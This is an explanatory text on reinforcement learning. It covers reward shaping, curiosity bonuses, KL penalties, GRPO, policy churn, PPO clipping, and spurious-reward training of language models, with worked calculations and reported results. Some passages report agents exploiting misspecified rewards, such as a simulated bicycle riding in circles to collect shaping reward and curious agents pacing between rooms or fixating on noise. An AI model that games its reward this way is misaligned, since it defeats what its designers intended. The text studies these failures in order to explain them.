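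In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under the best play. A reward 300 steps ahead keeps 5 per cent of its weight when the discount factor γ is 0.99 and 74 per cent when it is 0.999. Burda and colleagues trained an agent that also received a bonus for exploring, and found that raising the discount factor on the game's rewards from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance. Raising the discount factor on the exploration bonus as well made performance worse. However, scores in this game vary a lot between runs, and a repeat of the best setting with more runs gave quite different numbers.

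### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

When rewards are rare, designers often add smaller ones for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The added rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 report quoted in Klassen's lecture slides (2016), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm describe training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

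The same problem can occur in the corridor. Suppose the designer adds 3 coins whenever the agent moves to a square further right, and γ is 0.9. Walking straight out on the right is worth 3 + 2.7 + 8.1 = 13.8. Pacing between squares 1 and 2 forever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so the best policy is never to leave.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, published in 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to every step's reward

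$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a state with a higher potential generally brings a bonus, and moving back brings a matching penalty. Along any sequence of states, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 once the game ends, the shaping terms add only −Φ(s₀) to the return. Shaping therefore changes the return from a given state by the same amount whatever the agent does next, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

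With potentials of 0, 3 and 6 on the three squares, stepping from square 1 to square 2 brings a bonus of 2.7, and stepping back brings a penalty of 3. With discounting, the two steps add 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0 to the return, so the agent gains nothing by pacing back and forth. Walking out on the right has a return of 2.7 + 2.16 + 3.24 = 8.1, the same as without shaping, but the agent now receives a positive reward on its first step to the right.

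According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other added reward may make the best policy worse at the original task unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such bonuses are sometimes harmless. If the rightward bonus in the corridor were 1 coin instead of 3, pacing would earn at most 5.7, less than the 10 earned by walking out. But the designer has to check this for each environment, whereas potential-based shaping is safe in all of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to all changes of reward that preserve the best policies, including ones that do not simply add a bonus.

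Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares an agent that uses potential-based shaping with one that instead has the potentials added to its initial Q-values, and proves that both make the same updates throughout learning. The two agents also behave identically under many ways of choosing actions. Potential-based shaping therefore changes the reward but works like a better initial guess of the Q-values. It can still affect the policy that training produces, because the result of a run that stops early or gets stuck may depend heavily on the initial Q-values.

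### Curiosity bonuses

A curiosity bonus rewards the agent for reaching states that are new to it. The simplest version counts visits and adds 1/√n to the reward on the nth visit to a state, so the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. The bonus is not potential-based, but it fades as the agent explores, so the objective gradually returns to the original.

Counting does not work when almost every screen is slightly different. Many systems therefore train a second network to predict the next screen's features from the current screen and the agent's action, and use the prediction error as the bonus. Unlike the errors in UNREAL's auxiliary tasks, this error becomes part of the reward, so the agent learns to seek out situations that the second network predicts badly.

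In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, without the game's rewards or any signal that an episode had ended. The agents still scored higher than a random agent in about 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on the features. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew long enough to break the game's emulator.

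In Breakout, a curious agent's score can rise even though the score is not part of its training. Hitting bricks earns points and leaves more complicated patterns of bricks, which are harder to predict. Losing all its lives returns the agent to a familiar wall of bricks, so it learns to stay alive. The score did not cause this behaviour, yet someone who assumed the agent was maximising it would often predict the agent's actions correctly. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to place new sights where they want players to go. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, seeking novelty does not lead to a high score, and the curious agents could do worse than random play.

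Curiosity can also help an agent find a reward it would otherwise miss. In a nine-room maze with a single reward at the goal, an agent without a curiosity bonus did not reach the goal in any run, while an agent with the bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

The bonus fails when something stays unpredictable however often the agent sees it. Suppose a prediction network guesses the result of a coin toss, coded as 0 or 1. Its best guess is 0.5, so the squared error, which serves as the bonus, is 0.25 every time. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, watching coin tosses forever is worth 0.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 25. That is more than a one-off reward of 1 for reaching a goal, unless the designer makes the bonus much smaller.

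Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment about an agent that keeps watching random static. Burda and colleagues recreated it by placing a television in their maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though in some long runs the agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues designed random network distillation, the method in their other paper, to avoid this failure. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce these numbers, and its error is the bonus. The numbers depend only on the current screen, so chance events do not make them unpredictable. The agent's total reward is the game's reward plus this bonus.

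In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. An otherwise similar agent, rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen, averaged only 400 and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so no network could predict which room would appear next when the agent was near a doorway.

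Once an agent trained with random network distillation had collected all the rewards it could reliably obtain, it often kept playing with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Explaining this behaviour requires counting the exploration bonus, as well as the game's score, as part of the objective.

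### The best policy under a penalty

The last two additions depend on the policy's action probabilities. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability across actions, and a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty discourages it from departing from a reference policy. A short calculation shows how each affects the best policy.

Take a single decision, such as a language model's complete response y to one prompt. With a reward r(y), a reference policy and a penalty weight β, the objective is

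$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, which is 0 when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise J. This requires the rate at which J changes with π(y) to be the same for every response. That rate is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β, so for some constant c,

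$$r(y) - \beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = c$$

Solving for π(y), and choosing c so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

J has only one peak, so this is the best policy. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results.

An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference policy gives every action the same probability. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(r/β). If one of two actions has a reward 1 higher than the other and β is 1, the best policy still takes the worse action 27 per cent of the time. This happens because the effective objective also rewards variety, not because training has failed.

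When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the entropy bonus also affects which states it visits. With β at 1, a state that offers ten equally good continuations is worth log 10 (about 2.3) more than a state with only one. Switching off the randomness after training, as Degrave and colleagues did with their plasma controller, does not remove this preference for states with more options.

Suppose a language model can respond in two ways, A and B, and B earns 1 more reward than A. The reference policy chooses B 10 per cent of the time, so the odds of B are 1 to 9. At a β of 1, the best policy multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.72, which raises B's share to 23 per cent. At a β of 0.25, it multiplies them by e⁴, or about 55, which raises B's share to 86 per cent. If we predicted the model's behaviour from reward alone, we would expect B every time in both cases.

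### Separating the reference policy from the reward

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} + \frac{r(B)-r(A)}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right is the reference policy's contribution and the second is the reward's. In the example, they work out as follows:

| β | Reference policy's part | Reward's part | Total log-odds of B | B's share |
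|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.20 | +0.25 | −1.95 | 12% |
| 1 | −2.20 | +1.00 | −1.20 | 23% |
| 0.25 | −2.20 | +4.00 | +1.80 | 86% |

The two contributions balance when β is about 0.46. B's higher reward outweighs the reference policy's bias toward A only when β is below that value.

The split is exact for log-odds but not for percentages. With β = 1, adding the reward to the reference policy raises B's share from 10 to 23 per cent, a gain of 13 points. Adding the same reward to a neutral policy would raise it from 50 to 73 per cent, a gain of 23 points. The number of percentage points due to the reward therefore depends on the policy to which it is added.

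The formula also assumes that training has reached the best policy for the penalised objective. Training usually stops earlier, and the network may be unable to represent that policy. If the measured log-odds differ from the formula's prediction, the difference comes from the course of training rather than from the reward or the penalty.

The reference policy also has to stay fixed. Suppose a designer trains to the optimum with β at 1, makes the result the new reference policy, and does this for four rounds in total. Each round adds 1 to the log-odds of B, so four rounds have the same effect as a single round with β at 0.25, and B's share is again 86 per cent. With enough rounds, the original reference policy has little effect on the result.

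A and B must also be single responses, or groups whose responses all earn the same reward. If rewards vary within B, its average reward is not enough to calculate its share. Suppose half of B's responses, by reference probability, earn 2 more than A and the other half earn the same as A. B's average advantage is still 1, but at a β of 1 its share is 32 per cent instead of 23, because the exponential gives disproportionate weight to the responses with higher rewards.

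The reward in the formula must be the quantity that training maximises on average. GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so putting its raw rewards into the formula gives only a rough guide. Earlier rewards may also have shaped the reference policy. If an earlier stage of training rewarded B, the first term already includes that effect.

### Do current training runs keep the penalty?

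Work published in 2025 and 2026 is divided on including a KL penalty in GRPO, though the usual definition still has one. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) writes the penalty with a fixed reference policy, and *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) also includes a KL term in its objective.

Others leave the penalty out for different reasons. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets its weight to 0, citing earlier work in which removing it improved performance. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, removes it because two graphics processors did not have enough memory to hold both the model and a reference copy. This changed the objective but did not reduce it to correctness alone. The accuracy score was multiplied by a format score, so a correct answer with a format score of 0 would earn nothing.

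The strongest recent evidence for keeping a penalty comes from *Target Policy Optimization* (2026). In its experiments with rare rewards at the end of an attempt, GRPO collapsed without the penalty, and its errors increased during training. A penalty weight of 0.04 made training more stable. But this penalty measured departure from the policy that had just generated the data, because the models were trained from scratch and had no separate reference policy.

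If the reference policy in a KL penalty is updated each time the program gathers new data, the penalty doesn't keep pulling the model back towards its original behaviour, as it would with a fixed reference. It mainly limits how far the model moves between batches of data, so it is closer to clipping policy updates than to changing the objective. *Target Policy Optimization* used a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001 in its experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

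These are mostly small research runs, so they are weak evidence about practice at the largest laboratories. But they show that "trained with GRPO" does not fully specify what a model was trained to maximise, which also depends on the penalty's weight and the policy it is measured against.

With no penalty, the best policy in the example always chooses B, however rarely the original model did. But training still starts from the original model. If that model chooses B 10 per cent of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 43 per cent chance of containing no B. If it chooses B once in a thousand times, the chance is 99 per cent. A group without B provides no comparison to show that B is better, so the original model can still determine whether training ever finds the response its objective favours.

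## Does each training update move the agent towards more reward?

An update to a deep Q-learning or policy-gradient agent can lower its return, even when the program is working as intended. Most of these updates follow the gradient of another quantity that designers expect to rise or fall with return. Some common methods use updates that do not follow the gradient of any quantity.

### More accurate estimates, worse choices

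DQN's update follows the gradient of the squared difference between a value estimate and its target, not the gradient of the agent's return. Reducing this difference can even make the agent play worse.

Suppose action A has a true return of 10 and action B a return of 8, and the agent currently estimates them at 6 and 5. It correctly prefers A. It then tries B at random, and an update with a learning rate of 0.5 raises B's estimate from 5 to 6.5, halfway to its true return. The total squared error falls from 25 to 18.25, but the agent now prefers B, so its return falls from 10 to 8. Further updates on B only bring its estimate closer to 8. If the agent stops acting at random, it never tries A again, so it never discovers the mistake.

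Q-learning could not easily maximise the return directly by gradient ascent, because the return of a greedy policy changes in jumps. Most small changes to the weights leave the highest-valued action the same, so the return doesn't change. When a different action becomes the highest-valued, the return jumps up or down.

The policy improvement theorem is the textbook link between values and return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a policy that is greedy with respect to the current policy's value function is at least as good as the current policy. In the example, correct values of 10 and 8 would have kept the agent on A. But DQN changes its policy after every batch of 32 transitions, long before its value estimates are correct for the policy being replaced.

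### The missing discount factor

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, so their updates might seem certain to point uphill in average return. The correct gradient of the discounted return is

$$\nabla J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Most programs leave out the factor γ^t, though they still discount the rewards inside G. An agent trained with the factor would learn little from the later part of a long game, where γ^t is close to 0.

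Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the shortened update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. Their counterexample has two decisions. The agent first continues with probability p or stops. If it continues, it collects a reward of 1 with probability q or gets nothing. Each probability has its own parameter.

If the updates followed the gradient of some quantity, the total change in that quantity between two policies would be the same by every route. Suppose γ is 0.5 and both probabilities, p and q, rise from 0.2 to 0.8. The shortened update gives a slope of γq in the direction of p and a slope of p in the direction of q. Raising p first gives a total change of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54, while raising q first gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.36. Because the totals differ, the shortened update is not the gradient of any quantity.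 Restoring the missing factor of γ changes the slope in the direction of q to γp, and both routes then give 0.30.

An update can fail to be a gradient and still lead somewhere useful. Nota and Thomas point out that the expected update in ordinary temporal-difference learning, which bootstraps in the same way as Q-learning, is generally not a gradient either. It nevertheless converges to a reasonable estimate when the data are on-policy and the value function is linear. They therefore looked for a case where the shortened policy gradient leads to a bad policy, and found one where it leads to the worst policy available:

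| Policy | Reward for first decision | Reward for second decision | Reward that follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | +1 | −2 | +100 | +99 |
| Always B | −1 | +2 | −100 | −99 |

A single parameter sets the probability of A in every state, and γ is 0, so each decision is credited only with its immediate reward. Choosing A gives a higher discounted return, which is just the first reward, and a higher total reward. The shortened update, which omits the factor γ^t, gives both decisions full weight. The first decision pushes the parameter towards A, but the second pushes it towards B twice as strongly, so the agent learns to choose B almost every time. If the update included γ^t, the second decision would have a weight of 0 and the agent would learn to choose A.

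This failure occurs even without noise, because the calculation uses exact average updates. It requires the states to share a parameter, which is normal in a neural network. Nota and Thomas set γ to 0 for simplicity and say that similar cases exist at 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough.

They also reviewed eight popular algorithms, including PPO and soft actor-critic. All eight left out the factor, and only one of the accompanying papers mentioned the omission. But the theorem applies to only some uses of these algorithms. The paper's October 2026 revision limits it to on-policy updates summed over an episode, without replay or entropy bonuses, and excludes objectives that PPO computes from a fixed batch of data. When an episode has only one decision, the missing factor is 1, so omitting it changes nothing.

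Methods that leave out the factor often work well, and Nota and Thomas regard the reason as an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update without the factor as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. This may partly explain why these methods work, since the two are identical when γ is 1 and most designers choose a γ close to 1.

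### Policy churn

How much an agent's policy changes with each update is easy to measure, but few people seem to have done so before Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. They defined the change between two policies in a state s as the amount of probability that moves from one action to another:

$$W(\pi,\pi' \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)\big|$$

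For greedy policies, this is 1 if the preferred action changes and 0 if it stays the same. Averaged over states, W is the share of states in which the preferred action has changed. The researchers measured W on states from the replay buffer by comparing the Q-network with a target network exactly one update old.

In Double DQN, each update changed the preferred action in about 9 per cent of states, averaged over 15 Atari games. In R2D2, which has a memory and gathers data from 192 copies of a game at once, the figure was about 6 per cent. At these rates, an agent would change its preferred action in each state about a million times over ten million updates. Schaul and colleagues call this policy churn, because most of the change may be unnecessary.

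In measurements, the greedy policy changes in 10 per cent of states after about one update, which surprised practitioners. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them, including three of DQN's inventors, to guess the number of updates. The median guess was 1,000, and the guesses ranged from one to a million.

Much of this change cannot be improving the agent, because it continues after the agent has stopped getting better. In Pong, where the agent's play was arguably already optimal, the preferred action still changed in about 5 per cent of states per update. By contrast, value iteration, which updates an exact table, solved the small game Catch after changing the preferred action an average of only 0.09 times per state in total.

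To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues removed the likely sources one at a time. Churn stayed high when they trained on data from a frozen policy, so a changing data distribution was not the main cause. It also stayed high when they replaced bootstrapped targets with the frozen policy's returns. It fell sharply when they froze every layer except the last. Their best explanation is that churn comes from noisy updates to a deep network, where a batch of 32 transitions can alter the estimates for every state and action.

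An agent can change which actions it chooses this often and still play well because many choices don't matter. For example, the joystick may have no effect while a character is falling, and going up and then left may lead to the same place as going left and then up. Schaul and colleagues call the set of policies with the same value as a given policy its null space. Updates can move the policy within this set without changing the return.

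### Exploration that nobody designed

Churn makes an agent try different actions, as DQN's random actions do, because the agent's preferred action in a state has often changed by the time it returns there. Schaul and colleagues separated these two sources of exploration in a four-way test with Double DQN on 15 games, with three runs per setting.

The experiments used a random-action probability, ε, of either 0.01 or 0. The agent chose its actions with either the latest Q-network or the target network, which stayed fixed for 7,500 updates (120,000 frames) at a time. Using the target network removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour without changing the learning rule.

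| Random actions | Acts with the latest network (churn) | Acts with the target network (little churn) |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | The standard agent | Scored lower in some games |
| ε = 0 | Still played well in many games | Collapsed in most games |

An agent acting with the target network is also slower to use what it has learned, but Schaul and colleagues argue that this delay is too small to explain its lower scores, because 120,000 frames is a tiny part of a run of 200 million. All four versions took frequent random actions during the first 2 per cent of training, as is usual, so the test provides little evidence about exploration at the start.

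The collapse in the bottom right of the table shows that the agents needed some exploration, and the bottom left shows that churn alone could often provide it. Churn may even explore better than random actions in some respects. The next greedy step often undoes an isolated random one, whereas a changed network can follow a different course for many steps. Churn also tends to favour actions that the agent already rates almost as highly as the best one, which is safer in games where some actions are deadly.

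The agents had much more churn than they needed. In another experiment, a separate copy of the network chose the actions, and refreshing it about once every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit. Schaul and colleagues speculate that researchers may have unknowingly selected for churn by discarding agents that explored too little, but they say they have no evidence for this.

These results make it harder to explain how an agent came to find a reward. In many games, DQN would have found enough reward without its random actions, because training a deep network on small batches has the side effect of making the agent explore. Someone reading the code would still credit the random actions, because they are its only explicit form of exploration.

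### Reducing churn

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, extended the idea of churn to value estimates and to actor-critic methods. They show that an update on state s changes the estimate in another state s̄ by roughly

$$\text{learning rate} \times \big(\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s)\cdot\nabla_\theta Q(s)\big) \times \delta(s)$$

where δ is the error that the update is correcting. The middle term measures how far the two estimates depend on the same weights, and in a table it is 0.

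Churn in the values changes which actions look best, so the policy changes too. The new policy alters the targets for the next value update, so value churn and policy churn can amplify each other. To weaken this cycle, Tang and Berseth draw a second batch of data at each update and penalise changes to the network's outputs on that batch. They report less churn and better learning on several sets of tasks, with larger gains for wider and deeper networks.

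This seems to conflict with the finding that churn helps exploration. However, Schaul and colleagues removed churn from the agent's actions, while Tang and Berseth only reduced it in the learning process. If agents need only a small part of their churn to explore, a designer can remove much of the rest without harming exploration.

Later work applies the same idea to other problems. *Mitigating plasticity loss in continual reinforcement learning by reducing churn* (Tang et al., 2025) concerns networks that lose their ability to learn as their tasks change. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) proposes not updating the policy until its value estimates have settled. In Four Rooms, a small maze, PPO began changing its policy while its estimates still contained large errors, including overestimates in areas it rarely visited. The policy got worse in those areas and then began to avoid them,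 so the agent never gathered the data that would have corrected the estimates. The proposed method kept visiting these areas and found the optimal policy. This shows that a bad update can stop the agent from collecting the data needed to reverse it, though one small maze can't show how common this is.

### PPO's clipped objective

The most widely used method of limiting policy changes is the one in PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to make several passes over each batch of data instead of discarding it after one step. After the first step, however, the data come from a slightly outdated policy, and further steps can become destructively large. PPO therefore maximises

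$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the agent took it. The advantage Â estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − c and 1 + c, where c is commonly 0.2.

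Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 2. Raising its probability to 0.6 brings the ratio to 1.2 and the objective to 2.4. Raising it further doesn't increase the objective, so the gradient for that action drops to 0. If updates on other data have instead pushed the probability down to 0.3, the ratio is 0.6, the unclipped value is 1.2 and the clipped value is 1.6. The objective uses the smaller value, 1.2, which still changes with the probability, so the update can push the probability back up. Clipping therefore removes the gradient for going too far in the favoured direction but keeps the gradient for correcting a mistake. Language-model training also uses clipping, which *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as an approximation to a hard limit on each policy change.

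Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with c at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39, largely because it did far worse than random on one task. On this evidence, clipping looked like the reason for PPO's success.

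### How much of PPO's success came from clipping

PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), explicitly limits the KL divergence between successive policies. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared the standard PPO program with TRPO and found nine differences that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. They included special initial weights, a learning rate that shrinks during training, normalised observations and limits on the gradient. Two of the nine altered the rewards, one by dividing them by a running measure of the spread of returns and the other by clipping them.

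The researchers then tested the core algorithms with and without these extras, training at least 80 agents for each average:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with its usual extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with similar extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with extras but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

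In the usual comparison, between the first and third rows, PPO leads TRPO by 501, 470 and 220 points. Without the extras, PPO trails by 56 points in the first case and leads by 99 and 88 in the others, so most of its advantage came from the extras. On Humanoid, TRPO with extras beat standard PPO by a wide margin.

The last row is harder to interpret. PPO without clipping did better on all three tasks than PPO with clipping but no extras, contrary to what one might infer from the score of −0.39. But Engstrom and colleagues searched for this version's best combination of extras and its best learning rate. On Walker2d, that rate was less than a fifth of the rate for standard PPO. Smaller steps can partly substitute for clipping, so the result shows that clipping can be replaced, not that it is useless.

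Clipping also doesn't impose the limit that its formula suggests. At the start of each round of updates, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping doesn't change the first step, and nothing in the objective prevents that step from overshooting. Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios in PPO consistently exceeded the limit. The average KL divergence between successive policies did stay small, but it changed differently over training with and without the extras. So details that the original paper barely mentioned affected both the final score and how far the policy moved at each update.

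### Do the steps track true return?

PPO's objective approximates return reliably only near the policy that gathered the data. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how well PPO and TRPO follow the quantity they are meant to increase. Both normally estimate each gradient from about 2,000 steps of experience. The researchers compared the direction of this estimate with that of a much better one, computed from a million or more steps, which they treated as the true gradient.

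Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions agree, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. By this measure, the usual gradient estimates agreed poorly with the true gradient, and agreement was worse later in training and on harder tasks. The similarity was sometimes 0 or negative, yet the agents kept improving.

Ilyas and colleagues also mapped how the stand-in objective and the true return changed along the direction of an update. The two rose together early in training, but later, steps that raised the stand-in often lowered the true return. More data largely fixed this for TRPO. The mismatch persisted for PPO even with several orders of magnitude more data than usual, so sampling noise can't fully explain it. The maps cover selected moments in training, so they don't show what share of all updates lowered the return.

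The critic had a similar problem. It fitted its training targets well, but its estimates differed from the policy's actual returns by about 50 per cent. Still, agents trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward, so a component can evidently improve learning a great deal even when it does its intended task badly.

### Noisy steps over a whole run

Training can reliably improve an agent even if individual updates are unreliable. Suppose each update independently raises the return by 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise lowers it by 1. After 10,000 updates, about 4,500 have made the agent worse, but the expected total gain is 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 100, so a net loss is practically impossible. The agents that Ilyas and colleagues studied did improve, so something like this probably happens in much of successful training.

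The reply works when the errors are independent and the average step moves the agent towards more reward. It fails in the example from Nota and Thomas, where the average step itself leads to the worst policy, and in the maze, where errors changed which data the agent gathered and so reinforced themselves. More updates of the same kind would make both failures more certain.

Where the reply succeeds, it supports a training explanation at the scale of a whole run. The agent plays well because, over many updates, behaviour that led to more reward became more frequent. We can't infer from this that any particular update improved the agent, or that a habit it acquired during training ever raised its return.

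The reply gives less support to an optimality explanation, because steady improvement can stop short of the best policy. Ilyas and colleagues note that their agents remained far below the highest possible reward. The reply also has no bearing on whether an agent represents reward and aims at it, since a policy can improve steadily with or without representing reward.

Even the rewards an agent received in training don't explain choices that make no difference to the return. If a Pong agent that already wins every point moves its paddle up rather than down while the ball is far away, its reward history may favour neither move. The agent could have moved up simply because of which 32 transitions the program happened to draw for the latest update.

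## Why can a language model improve when its reward is random?

If a coin toss decides the reward, all policies earn the same return on average and are equally optimal. Knowing which policies are optimal therefore doesn't help predict what the agent will learn. Yet some language models trained this way have become much better at mathematics tests.

These experiments used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The usual learning rule is GRPO, described earlier, which scores each attempt against others at the same problem.

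### One GRPO update, step by step

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose it writes a group of four answers to one problem, and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. GRPO's group-relative scores, or advantages, are therefore:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-0.25}{0.433} \approx 1.73, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

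Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the update also makes a faulty step in the correct answer more likely. If all four answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect.

Training programs often make several updates on one batch of answers, so GRPO applies PPO's clipping rule to the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, usually with limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

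If a coin toss replaces the checking program, every answer in the group has the same chance of receiving each advantage. The advantages in a group always add up to 0, so each answer's advantage is 0 on average, whether it is correct or not. This is true even if the model is usually right, because most of the penalised answers will then be correct, just like most of the rewarded ones.

### Five rewards for the same model

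In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. They varied only the reward, and tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It scored 49.4 per cent before training.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
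| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The original model's most common answer, on problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the box that the prompt asked for | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that training with the incorrect reward still favoured largely sound reasoning, because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones. An answer also had to be clearly stated to match the label, so this reward may have partly worked like the format reward. Neither suggestion explains the gains from the random reward, which does not depend on the answer. Training still eventually produced large gains with random reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 instead of 0.5. With a probability of 0, the model did not change, because all the advantages were 0.

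The effect was much weaker on newer problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the random and incorrect rewards each raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the true reward. On the 2025 edition, which contains problems written after the model's training data ended, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and the true reward did clearly better.

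Shao and colleagues repeated the experiments on eight other models. Several of the rewards in the table also helped Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but the spurious ones almost never helped Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute's OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. The reward and the learning rule were the same, so the difference must have come from something in the original models.

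### Python that never runs

One difference was that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its answers. Before this training, 65 per cent of its answers to MATH-500 contained code, although it could not run the code and had to write the supposed output itself. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. The model got 60.9 per cent of these answers right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code gradually rose to as much as 95.6 per cent.

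If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score from 49.4 to about 59.5 per cent, which is about half of the gain from random rewards. The calculation is rough, because the model may have used code on problems that suited code, but it suggests that other things changed as well. Shao and colleagues mention avoiding repetition as another useful habit that training can easily strengthen.

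They also tested whether reasoning in code raises scores. Making the model start each answer by saying it would use Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. When they combined the format reward with a rule that gave no reward to answers containing Python, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they applied the same rule to the incorrect reward, the model kept its gain on MATH-500 but gained less on harder tests.

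The base model already had a useful habit of writing code in its answers, and training made it do this more often. This explains why the gains depended on the model. OLMo2-7B never wrote code, so it had no such habit to strengthen. A further-trained version of it wrote code 98 per cent of the time but did worse with code than without.

Chance may partly explain why a coin-toss reward strengthens the habit of using code rather than weakening it. Suppose random updates push the log-odds of using code up or down with equal probability, in small steps. If code use starts at 65 per cent, it will reach 95 per cent before it reaches 5 per cent in about 60 per cent of runs, because it starts closer to the upper limit. With the accuracies above, these runs end with a score of about 59 per cent, and the rest end at about 30 per cent. The average is 48 per cent, slightly below the starting score, even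 though most runs improved. A few rising curves are therefore not evidence that training pushes a model in a consistent direction.

### Does clipping favour likely tokens?

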